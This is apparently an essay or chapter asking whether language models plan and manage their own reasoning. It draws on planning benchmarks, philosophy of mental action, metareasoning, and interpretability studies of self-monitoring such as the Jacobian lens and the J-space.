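All of these systems produce plans that the model alone would often miss. People disagree about whether that makes the model a planner, and to settle this we first need to know what each part of the system does.

| System | Proposes actions | Searches | Checks | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Model | Program, guided by the model's ratings | Model | Size of the steps, search method |
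| LLM-Modulo | Model | Model, by trying again | Validator and other critics | Critics and the files they use |
| LLM+P | Planner | Planner | Planner | Domain file, sample translation |
| Model-written heuristics | Planner | Planner, guided by the model's code | Planner | PDDL files, training tasks, search method |
| Million-step Hanoi | Model | Nobody | Votes | Rule for every move, division into steps |

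Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the whole system does the planning and the model only contributes ideas. Critics check those ideas and provide the guarantee that a plan is correct. They compare the model to a know-it-all whose suggestions are useful as long as someone else verifies them. They take the same view of Tree of Thoughts, and regard its tree as a way of producing varied prompts that people had designed for each puzzle. Their view is hard to dispute for LLM+P, where GPT-4 never chooses an action.

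However, the general claim that language models "can't plan" no longer holds. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as the best classical planner without using tools. A validator checked each answer only once, after the model had finished, and gave the model no feedback, so it did not help find the plans.

The opposing view is that a model that writes a search program, runs it and uses the result is itself planning. People plan with maps, timetables and software, and a logistics manager who writes a routing program gets credit for the routes. In a draft chapter, *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares language models to the human language faculty, which is one component of intelligence and works by coordinating others such as memory and imagination. He considers it a mistake to ask whether the language model has a general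 ability by itself. This gives some support to crediting the combined system, but it leaves open whether the model deserves most of the credit.

Part of the disagreement goes away once we separate two plans. When a model writes a program to solve Blocksworld, the program chooses the sequence of block moves. The model chooses the steps for getting there, such as reading the problem, writing the code, running it, looking at the output and fixing errors. It can be good at choosing these steps without being able to work out for itself what happens after "pick up B".

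Experimenters can also measure how much the model contributes by replacing one part of the system and keeping the others. Yao and colleagues did this with the Game of 24.

| Proposes equations | Rates them | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |

The search program was the same in every row, so the differences come from the models, mostly from the quality of their proposals. By the same reasoning, Pyperplan solved the 130 additional tasks because of R1's heuristics. Pyperplan itself ensured that every plan was valid.

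In that experiment, though, people decided that the problem called for a heuristic, which search to use, and how to pick the best of 25 attempts. R1 wrote only the heuristic. Other researchers have asked models to write more. Corrêa and colleagues describe one approach in which models wrote the code that generates successor states and tests for the goal, and people corrected the mistakes. In another, a model wrote a complete program for solving a whole domain without search. The second approach suits Spanner but not Sokoban, because nobody knows a simple method that always solves Sokoban.

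The 2026 results on models that build their own tools are mixed. In AstroAgentBench, models wrote and repaired solvers for space missions, and these solvers come closest to what the second side of the dispute has in mind. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, the programs that Qwen3.5-27B wrote mostly lowered its accuracy, and a scratchpad did not help most of the small models.

A sharper test would give a model a new kind of problem and a programming environment, with no hint that search is needed. Some of the problems should be solvable by a simple rule, as the Tower of Hanoi is, and others should require search. A model that can plan its own problem-solving should write a rule for the first kind and a search for the second, and should switch methods when its first program fails. Running the same model with a mediocre search program already in place would show how much of its success came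 from choosing between a rule and a search.

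## Whether managing one's own thinking requires planning

A model that abandons a failing program and tries another method is managing its own problem-solving. One could argue that language models can't do this because they plan poorly and managing one's own thinking requires planning.

The claim that language models plan poorly is out of date for the strongest models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many tasks as the best classical planner. Even for weaker models, the conclusion that they don't manage their thinking is too strong, because poor planning would imply only that they manage it poorly. A model that fails on 30-action Blocksworld problems may still handle a two-step plan, such as checking a calculation and redoing it if it is wrong. The remaining claim is that managing one's thinking requires planning. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether this is true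 of people long before language models existed.

### Plans that organise later thinking

In the best-known account of how plans shape later thinking, the philosopher Michael Bratman describes plans as partial (*Rational Planning Agency*, 2017). A plan settles one question about the future, which raises further questions about how to carry it out and rules out options that conflict with it. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, a dissertation on agency in thought, gives the example of someone choosing between a beach holiday and a hiking trip. Once they settle on hiking, they stop comparing the two and start thinking about destinations, equipment and dates. This works only if the plan is fairly stable, because someone who kept reopening the choice would not get as far as booking the trip.

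The same pattern occurs in purely mental work. A mathematician who decides to try a proof by induction has settled how to spend the next hour. The mathematician then faces a smaller question, which quantity to use for the induction, and sets other approaches aside for now. Without that decision, the mathematician might start five proofs and finish none. Something similar may have happened to GPT-5-Thinking in the 8-puzzle, where it had to choose its route again at every move and kept returning to earlier positions.

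Bratman's account explains why plans are useful to anyone with limited time for thinking, but it does not show that every act of control needs a plan. The mathematician should also give up on induction at some point, and if noticing that point required full deliberation each time, the plan would save no effort. Something that takes less thought has to prompt the change, such as a sense that the algebra is getting worse.

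In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram used the word "plan" broadly, for any hierarchical process that controls the order of a series of operations, much as a program does in a computer. The basic unit of a plan is a loop called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that the loop compares the current state with the desired one, acts to reduce any difference, and repeats until no difference is left. Someone hammering a nail checks whether it sticks out, hits it if it does, and checks again. Someone checking a line of algebra can do the same, correcting it until it is right.

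If any such loop counts as a plan, then managing one's thinking requires plans almost by definition. But low scores in Blocksworld are not evidence that a model lacks plans of this kind, because a loop can run without looking ahead. A person hammering a nail does not have to work out in advance how many blows it will take, and the planner HSP, which restarts its search after too many moves without progress, does not predict where the restart will lead. The argument against language models works only if "planning" means the same thing throughout, so it has to mean what the tests measure, which is choosing a sequence of actions in advance because of where it leads.

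### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first thinking about how to act. People can also do that thinking well or badly. If doing it well required an earlier round of thinking, that round would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin to act.

The same argument applies to planning one's thoughts. Suppose a chess player can analyse moves intelligently only after planning which ones to analyse. Making that plan is also thinking, and the player could waste time on it or overlook something important. If every plan requires an earlier plan, the player never starts analysing moves.

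The regress stops if only ordinary thinking requires a plan and the player can make that plan without planning how to make it. But then some competent thinking happens without a plan, and it is unclear why checking a line of analysis could not happen in the same way. Ryle's argument rules out only the view that good thinking needs a plan at every level, so it doesn't prove that checking can always be done without one.

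Programmers face a practical version of the problem. A program that decides how long to search must spend time on that decision, and could spend more time deciding how long the decision should take. HSP and FF avoid this by following fixed rules that their programmers chose.

### How much of thinking is something people do

People plan actions, so if most thinking is not action, there is little in it to plan. Strawson (2003) defends a view of this kind in *Mental ballistics*. Antonia Peacocke's *Mental Action* summarises it as the claim that the most a person does in thought is to set the mind to a topic and wait for something to come. Seli's *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (2017) reports that Strawson counts only two kinds of mental event as actions: acts of will, and preparing the mind to receive thoughts. Strawson's main reason is that people do not intentionally control the judgements,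 decisions or ideas their thinking produces. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, quotes him calling even choice a "distinctively rational reflex".

Trying to remember a name makes the view plausible. A person can picture the face or go through the alphabet, but cannot decide to think "Margaret", because that decision would require already having the name in mind.

Peacocke thinks people do much more than this. Thinking can be intentional under a general description even when the thinker didn't choose the exact thought. In her example, someone playing the word game Mad Libs needs an adjective. If nouns come to mind, the player keeps looking, and when "squishy" turns up, the player has intentionally thought of an adjective. The player monitors each word to see whether it is an adjective and controls the search by continuing or stopping. The aim of finding an adjective guides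 the search, but the player hasn't worked out a sequence of steps.

Neither view makes planning necessary for managing thought. On Strawson's view, a person can plan the preparation, for instance by deciding to tackle the hardest problem in the morning, but does not control what follows. On Peacocke's view, people have more control, and much of it consists of correcting their thoughts as they arise.

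Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, treats the ability to stop a train of thought as central to mental autonomy. He distinguishes mental actions, which a person can suspend or end, from automatic mental behaviour such as mind-wandering. Someone who notices that they have been replaying an argument for ten minutes and stops has controlled their thinking in a single step.

Metzinger considers such control rare and has suggested that people lack it for about two-thirds of their conscious mental lives. The studies behind this figure interrupt people and ask whether their thoughts were about what they were doing. Philosophy Talk's *The Power of Thought* objects that this does not establish whether the thinking was intentional. A person washing dishes may be deliberately working out a shopping list.

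Even mind-wandering may involve some management. Junker argues that the mind monitors, evaluates and regulates wandering thoughts, although nobody intends their course. Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, also regards mind-wandering as more like action than most philosophers do. Junker draws on Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person acts by guiding an event as it happens, whatever started it. Frankfurt's example is a driver coasting downhill who is content with the car's speed and direction. The driver may never touch the brake, but is in control because they would intervene if something went wrong. Other philosophers hold that mind-wandering lacks this kind of guidance. If they are right, mind-wandering is not an example of managing thought without a plan, but the word game and the interrupted argument still are.

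### Attention, monitoring and control

In *Attention and Mental Control*, Jennings defines mental control as control of the mind by the mind, and treats attention as its main expression. Scientists mostly study mental control as *executive control*, whose core functions are switching between tasks, keeping a goal in mind and suppressing distractions.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard test of switching. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number, and have to infer from feedback which rule applies. The rule may change without warning, so to do well they must notice that it has stopped working and drop it. This takes both monitoring and control, but participants do not have to look further ahead than the next card. Executive control also helps people plan complex sequences of behaviour, but there planning depends on control, not the other way round.

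Jennings also discusses the worry that a theory of mental control puts a little person, or *homunculus*, inside the head to do the controlling. As with Ryle's regress, the theory would then have to explain what controls the homunculus. Many researchers now think that several brain systems share control, with no single controller.

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens developed an influential theory of monitoring and control that divides thinking into two levels. The *object level* does the remembering or problem-solving, and the *meta level* contains a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries instructions back down. For example, a student learning German vocabulary might sense through monitoring that a word has not stuck, then exercise control by going over it again.

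The meta level could use its model for planning, for example by predicting how much the student would remember after another ten minutes. But the theory requires only that the meta level receive feedback and send commands. The encyclopedia entry likewise lists planning one's mental efforts as one of several metacognitive skills, along with identifying errors and revising strategies.

Studies of young children are some of the best evidence that monitoring and control can occur without planning. In a 2008 experiment by Balcomb and Gerken, three-year-olds could skip questions in a memory task. A later test made them answer every question, and they did better on the ones they had not skipped. In another study, 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. The children in both studies responded to their own uncertainty in one step, at an age when they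 could not yet reason about their own mental states.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in monkeys, dolphins and rodents, but it is harder to interpret. An animal may skip a difficult trial because it has learned that such trials bring fewer rewards, without monitoring its memory. Recordings from animals that were sorting smells partly contradict this explanation, because activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, varied with how certain the animals were and was unrelated to their recent rewards. The entry reports growing agreement that many animals can evaluate their own performance using past outcomes, without having beliefs about their own minds.

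Feelings of certainty are quick and take little effort, but they can mislead. People who reason in a hurry may overlook something relevant and feel sure of an answer because it came easily. Doubt about one step also gives little guidance when several checks are useful only together.

### When a check is worth its cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how a computer should choose what to think about in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat each step of thinking as an action with a cost. Its value is

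value of computation = expected result after thinking − best result now − cost.

The "best result now" is the expected result of the option that currently looks best. More thinking is therefore worthwhile only if it might change the choice and the improvement is large enough to justify the time and computation it takes.

Suppose a solver has a clumsy plan that is certain to work and is worth 0.6. It also has a shortcut that is worth 1 if two assumptions are both true and 0 otherwise. Each assumption independently has a 50% chance of being true, so the shortcut is worth 0.25 on average. The solver can check either assumption, but each check subtracts 0.02 from the value it ends up with.

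Checking only one assumption is a waste. If it is false, the shortcut is worthless. If it is true, the shortcut's expected value rises to 0.5, which is still less than 0.6. The solver will use the clumsy plan in both cases, so the value of the check is

0.6 − 0.6 − 0.02 = −0.02.

Now suppose the solver checks the second assumption whenever the first turns out to be true. There is a 25% chance that both are true and the solver gets 1. Otherwise it falls back on the clumsy plan. The expected result is

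0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70,

a gain of 0.10. The solver always pays for the first check and pays for the second half of the time, so the expected cost is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.03.

| What the solver does | Expected result | Expected cost | Result minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the clumsy plan at once | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Checks one assumption only | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Always checks both | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
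| Checks the second only if the first is true | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

A solver with *one-step lookahead* evaluates each check as if it were the last, so it finds neither check worthwhile and never starts. Yet if someone told it that the first assumption was true, it would check the second, because the expected result would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Russell and Wefald used simplifications like this because considering every series of computations usually takes too much computing time. These simplifications often do no harm. For example, if each assumption had a 70% chance of being true, a single check could change the choice and would be worth 0.05, so the solver would start.

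A solver that plans over checks considers what it would do after each result, finds that the series of checks is worth 0.07, and starts the first one. This is planning in the same sense as in Blocksworld. The actions are checks, and the states are what the solver knows. The first check is useful only for what it makes possible later, like unstacking C in the three-block problem. The only difference is that this plan branches, because the second check depends on the result of the first.

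A trained habit can lead to the same behaviour without any of these calculations. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model for its result minus the cost of its checks. Attempts that follow the best routine average 0.67 and attempts without checks get 0.60, so training should eventually favour the routine. It may discourage it at first, though. If the model continues to the second check only a fraction q of the time after the first succeeds, starting changes its average reward by

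0.09q − 0.02.

This is negative unless q is above about 22%, so a model that rarely follows through learns not to start. But when it does start and the first assumption is true, continuing is worth 0.18. If the model sometimes tries a first check, it can learn to continue, and then to start.

Reinforcement learning researchers have a standard way to distinguish planning from habit. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans should change its first choice when later rewards, or the chances of reaching them, change. In the example, raising the cost of a check to 0.08 brings the expected cost of the series to 0.12, more than the 0.10 it gains. A planner would stop checking at once, while an agent following a fixed habit would keep checking until further training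 changed the habit. A more flexible habit might also respond to the cost, so a good test would use costs and probabilities unlike those in training.

The abstract uses its definition to criticise Bratman's view that people deliberate about what to pursue until they form an intention, and then plan how to do it. If planning is simulation, people choose ends and means together. The solver with the shortcut fits this description, since it cannot sensibly choose between its two options until it has considered how it would check the assumptions.

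Planning which assumptions to check soon takes a lot of computation. Each assumption can be unchecked, known to be true or known to be false, so n assumptions give 3ⁿ states of knowledge, which is 9 for two assumptions and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The solver would also have to decide whether so large a calculation was worth doing, which brings back Ryle's regress. Any practical system has to rely on a rule, a habit or a rough estimate at some point.

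Managing one's thinking therefore does not generally require planning. Planning helps most with starting a series of steps that are useful only together, and a habit can replace planning when the situation resembles past experience. A model that plans poorly might still be good at catching errors and abandoning bad approaches, but miss unfamiliar opportunities like the shortcut.

### A workspace for language agents

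Philosophers have also asked whether language models, and agents built from them, have the kind of organisation that people use to control their thoughts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, start from *global workspace theory*. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a central workspace that shares it with many specialised parts of the mind. They propose that a system is conscious if it meets four conditions:

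- It has several modules that process information in parallel.
- The modules' outputs compete for entry to the workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace's current contents influence which ones get in.
- The workspace maintains and manipulates this information, including in ways that make it more coherent.
- The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

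Planning is not one of the conditions, and an agent can plan without meeting them, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example shows. Park and colleagues (2023) created agents for a simulated town called Smallville. The agents stored their observations and goals as text, and at the end of each day every agent used GPT-3.5 to write a plan for the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents are probably not conscious, because everything goes into one long memory file without competing for a place.

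They then describe a modified agent that would meet the conditions, with separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A selection function passes 50 items at a time to the workspace. Ten are the most striking perceptions, and the rest are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. Forming plans and adding detail to them is only one of the workspace's jobs.

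Parts of this design resemble managing one's own thinking. The agent's situation affects what it considers next, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this kind of attention helps a system detect and correct errors. They also suggest that planning depends on such organisation, which is almost the reverse of the claim that managing thought requires planning. Their reason is that an agent whose picture of the world kept changing dramatically would struggle to form plans and carry them out.

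But their conclusion is about consciousness and depends on a disputed theory. In their design, ordinary code selects what enters the workspace, so success at managing attention would belong to the whole agent, not only to the language model. Anthropic researchers have since described the J-space as a workspace inside the network, where no programmer wrote the rule for what enters.

### Intentions and commitment

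Using a plan to manage thinking requires sticking to the plan for a while, so it matters whether language models have anything like intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act, which most theories of belief and desire also require.

Coding agents are among Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence for such dispositions. These agents divide a goal into smaller ones, run tests and try again when something fails, and they often write a list of steps and then follow it. But users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to credit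 the model with a lasting goal. In reply, they suggest that each session may involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not discuss whether these agents manage their own reasoning. Instability between sessions matters less for that purpose, because a plan for solving a problem only has to last until the problem is solved. An agent's list of steps can do much of what Bratman expects of a plan. It settles what to do next, leaves details for later and gives the agent a reason to ignore other options. Instability within a session would be more damaging, since an agent that dropped its list after every irrelevant remark would not really have a plan.

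In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams looks for intentions in language models by comparing their internal representations with five features of human intentions. As he explained in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, intentions direct behaviour, can concern the distant future, can be more or less abstract, commit a person to one option, and play a part in planning.

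One of Williams's examples is the *function vector*, a model's representation of a task. After seeing pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model forms one for finding opposites. If researchers insert it while the model is reading the word "common" on its own, the model produces "rare". His other example is the "rabbit" feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. He considers the evidence for planning fairly strong here, because the feature affects the whole line and not only its last word.

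The evidence for commitment is the weakest of the five. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, and both affect what the model writes. A person can want to visit both Denmark and Thailand this summer, but intending to spend the same week in each would be a mistake. The model's features are more like competing desires, and the model may end the line with different words if it writes it several times. Williams concludes that language models have representations that resemble intentions in many ways but differ in important ones.

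His examples concern what a model will write, not how it will think, so they are not direct evidence about self-management. They do suggest that a model's commitments might come from writing, since several options can stay active inside the network but only one gets written. If the model writes "I'll try induction", that decision stays in the text, where every later forward pass can use it, though the model may still ignore it.

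## Whether models can observe and steer their internal states

A model's written account of its own thinking may be only a plausible story. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 correctly using several mechanisms at once, including one that estimated a sum near 92. When asked how it did this, it described steps it had not carried out. On another calculation, its account was accurate. To tell whether a model is observing its internal state, researchers need to know that state independently of what the model writes, by measuring it or changing it themselves.

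### Labels computed from the model's own activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it, for instance by imagining a friendly spider while looking at a frightening one. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using first-person sentences that describe acceptable or unacceptable behaviour.

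For each sentence, a program averages the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens, which gives a vector h. It then measures how far h lies along a chosen direction w:

label = 1 if w · h > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold θ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label. The prompt shows the model up to 256 labelled sentences and describes the label as a score of "the activation of your brain", but does not reveal the direction.

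The model then does one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it predicts the label of a new sentence. In *explicit control*, it writes a sentence that should produce a given label. In *implicit control*, it gets the same instruction but the researchers supply the sentence, so only its processing of those words can change.

One direction best separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were *principal components*, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them from sentence to sentence. Most of these have no clear meaning.

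Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction and better on high-ranking components than on low-ranking ones. A simple classifier with access to all the hidden states did much better, so the model could report only part of the information in its hidden states.

To measure control, Ji-An and colleagues compared the hidden states when the model was aiming for label 1 and for label 0:

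d = (average position when aiming for 1 − average position when aiming for 0) / standard deviation.

Control was again strongest for the moral direction and stronger for high-ranking components. It tended to increase with model size and in later layers. When the researchers supplied the sentence, control was much weaker, and close to zero in the early layers. Much of the effect in explicit control therefore came from the words the model chose, which produce the desired activations when the model processes them as input.

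The control was also imprecise. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target direction by the average effect on all the directions they measured. This ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd, but below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They infer that the model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, although its hidden states have thousands. Even for high-ranking components, prompts aimed at other directions often had more effect on the component than prompts aimed at it.

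What a direction represents and how much sentences vary along it partly explain this pattern. A model that already distinguishes good behaviour from bad only has to learn which label goes with each. It can learn little from a direction along which sentences barely differ. Some differences between layers remain unexplained.

The reporting results do not establish that the model observes itself. Labels from the moral direction mostly match what any reader can see in the sentences, so a model could predict them by judging the text. A good control would give the same examples to a different model. If it predicted the labels equally well, the first model would have no special access to its own states. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim to have found an ability beyond ordinary learning from examples. Implicit control is better evidence, because the words stay the same while the hidden states shift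 in the requested direction.

### Injected thoughts

Experimenters can change a model's hidden states directly, so that the text gives no clue to the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so it was not simply claiming to detect something every time.

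### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal representations that such reports draw on. They used a method they called the *Jacobian lens* to find representations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to it affects the final layer at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes these effects, and the lens uses its average:

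J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, tokens t, and tokens t′ at or after t.

To read a hidden state h, the lens multiplies it by this table and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final hidden state into word probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

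The average covers 1,000 prompts because a single prompt mixes the representation's general effect with effects specific to that text. Strengthening the representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to say "eight" in a question about how many legs a spider has, and might make it more likely to say "web" in a story about an old house. Averaging over many unrelated texts removes most of these local effects and leaves the general tendency to say "spider".

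An older method, the *logit lens*, skips the correction and applies the last step directly to earlier layers, where it often produces nonsense. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" as the top word in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

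### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough directions could reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use at most about 25 of these directions, all with positive weights. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest such sum.

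In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, this part accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. It carries recognisable content from just over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the lens mostly shows the next output word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part matters more than the rest by swapping concepts. They measured how strongly two concepts were present in a hidden state, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. In one test, the model silently chose an item such as a sport and then named it. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it answer "rugby". In another, the model answered questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

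They then repeated the swaps with representations they had found without the lens, which they split into a J-space part and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part only | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder only | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

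The J-space part accounted for only about 6 to 15% of the variation in these representations but most of the effect on the answers. The last row suggests that the rest affected the answers mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

On a separate set of 50 two-step questions, swaps of the middle concept succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also made swaps at different depths to check whether the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". Swaps of the middle concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is consistent with the model working out the animal first and then the number of legs. Swapping a planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it.

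The method works less well for some concepts. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Sonnet 4.5 may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not correspond to single tokens.

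Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the injected-thought test with lens directions, and Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in a majority of trials. The researchers had already written the start of the answer, in which the model claimed to have detected a thought, so their version tests whether the model can identify an injected thought but not whether it notices one. The result is therefore not directly comparable with Opus 4.1's 20%. When they switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens, the reporting rate fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

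### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and "lemon", along with words for the activity, such as "thinking" and "imagine". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though in both cases the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

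The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction or mention. Mentioning it in the prompt made it appear almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, so much of what looks like deliberate focus may be ordinary priming. When the prompt named the concept but told the model it was irrelevant, the concept appeared much less often than after a mention alone. This is the experiment's best evidence that an instruction can weaken a representation.

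Telling a model not to think about the concept was much less effective: the concept appeared about as often as it did after simply mentioning it. People have the same difficulty when told not to think about a white bear.

The model could hold two concepts at once without much interference, but it had more difficulty combining calculation with another task. The answer to the silent sum appeared in 95% of trials when the sum was the only task and in 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept.

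Instructions affected the J-space much more than the rest of the network. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python moved "python" much higher in its lens readout. The same instruction hardly changed the output of a probe for Python code with the J-space part removed, although real Python code changed that output strongly.

### Failing to suppress a thought

In another test with 40 concepts, Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept still appeared among the top five lens words in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30% respectively.

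According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Claude seems to notice when it fails to suppress a thought. The paper it summarizes more cautiously calls the result a tentative trace of metacognition. Suppression failed almost every time, so there were few successes to compare with the failures, and the prohibition alone might have produced the words that suggested Claude had noticed. One test would be to compare prompts that ban a thought equally firmly but differ in how often the ban works.

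A different experiment links the J-space to control of what the model says. The researchers gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space did not stop the model from naming the country when asked, but it made the model say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. The early representation therefore seems to help the model avoid an answer that the text strongly suggests.

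### Removing the J-space

If the J-space supports reasoning in general, removing it should damage reasoning more than it damages fluent writing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that they would not simply prevent it from giving its answer.

When the intervention covered the widest range of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did nearly as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage, but its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets were well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with no intervention. Its next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-step questions.

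The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written intermediate results can apparently replace some of those in the J-space, which is the benefit that the theorems about chains of thought describe.

The researchers found the same division in a test with a Spanish passage, this time without removing anything. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish.

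### How close this is to a human workspace

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory it draws on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say a conscious machine must make information available for flexible use throughout the system and must monitor itself. They consider the J-space strong evidence of the first and preliminary evidence of the second.

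Dehaene and Naccache also list features of the human workspace that are missing or unproven.

| Feature of the human workspace | What they find in Claude |
|---|---|
| Sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information | Not fully demonstrated, but later tests found signs of it |
| Room for very few items | About 25 active words, but far fewer separate ideas |
| Specialised neurons with long connections | None; the J-space shares its units with other processing |
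| Activity that sustains itself through feedback loops | Largely absent |
| A body, and lasting memory of events | Absent |

Gurnee and colleagues ran new experiments in response to the first two points. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' representations and varied the proportions. The hidden state changed gradually with the blend in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to one country's representation or the other's. They also found that only about six unrelated words from a list stayed active at once across the layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

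Their answer on feedback loops is less complete. They argue that successive layers can substitute for a few rounds of feedback and that writing tokens extends the process, but they concede that this channel carries much less information than the brain's. For managing reasoning, the lack of a body probably matters little. It would be more useful to know whether the J-space represents confidence and the limits of the model's knowledge, and Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing this.

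### Does the lens find only what it was built to find?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that the lens measures little besides readiness to report. He thinks a theory that equates consciousness with reportable information can never be shown to be wrong, because the reports that should test it come from the same source as its predictions. He also doubts Anthropic's earlier work on introspection but gives no figures.

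The objection is fair for the tests of verbal report. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing them should change what the model reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Other results follow less directly from the method. Replacing "spider" with "ant" made the model say "6", not "ant". The language swap changed the model's answers about Spanish, but the model kept writing in Spanish. Hoel anticipates this response and argues that reportable information would naturally be useful for reasoning. That may be true, but it was still an open question whether the network reasons with the same representations it reports from, and the swaps show that it does for many two-step questions.

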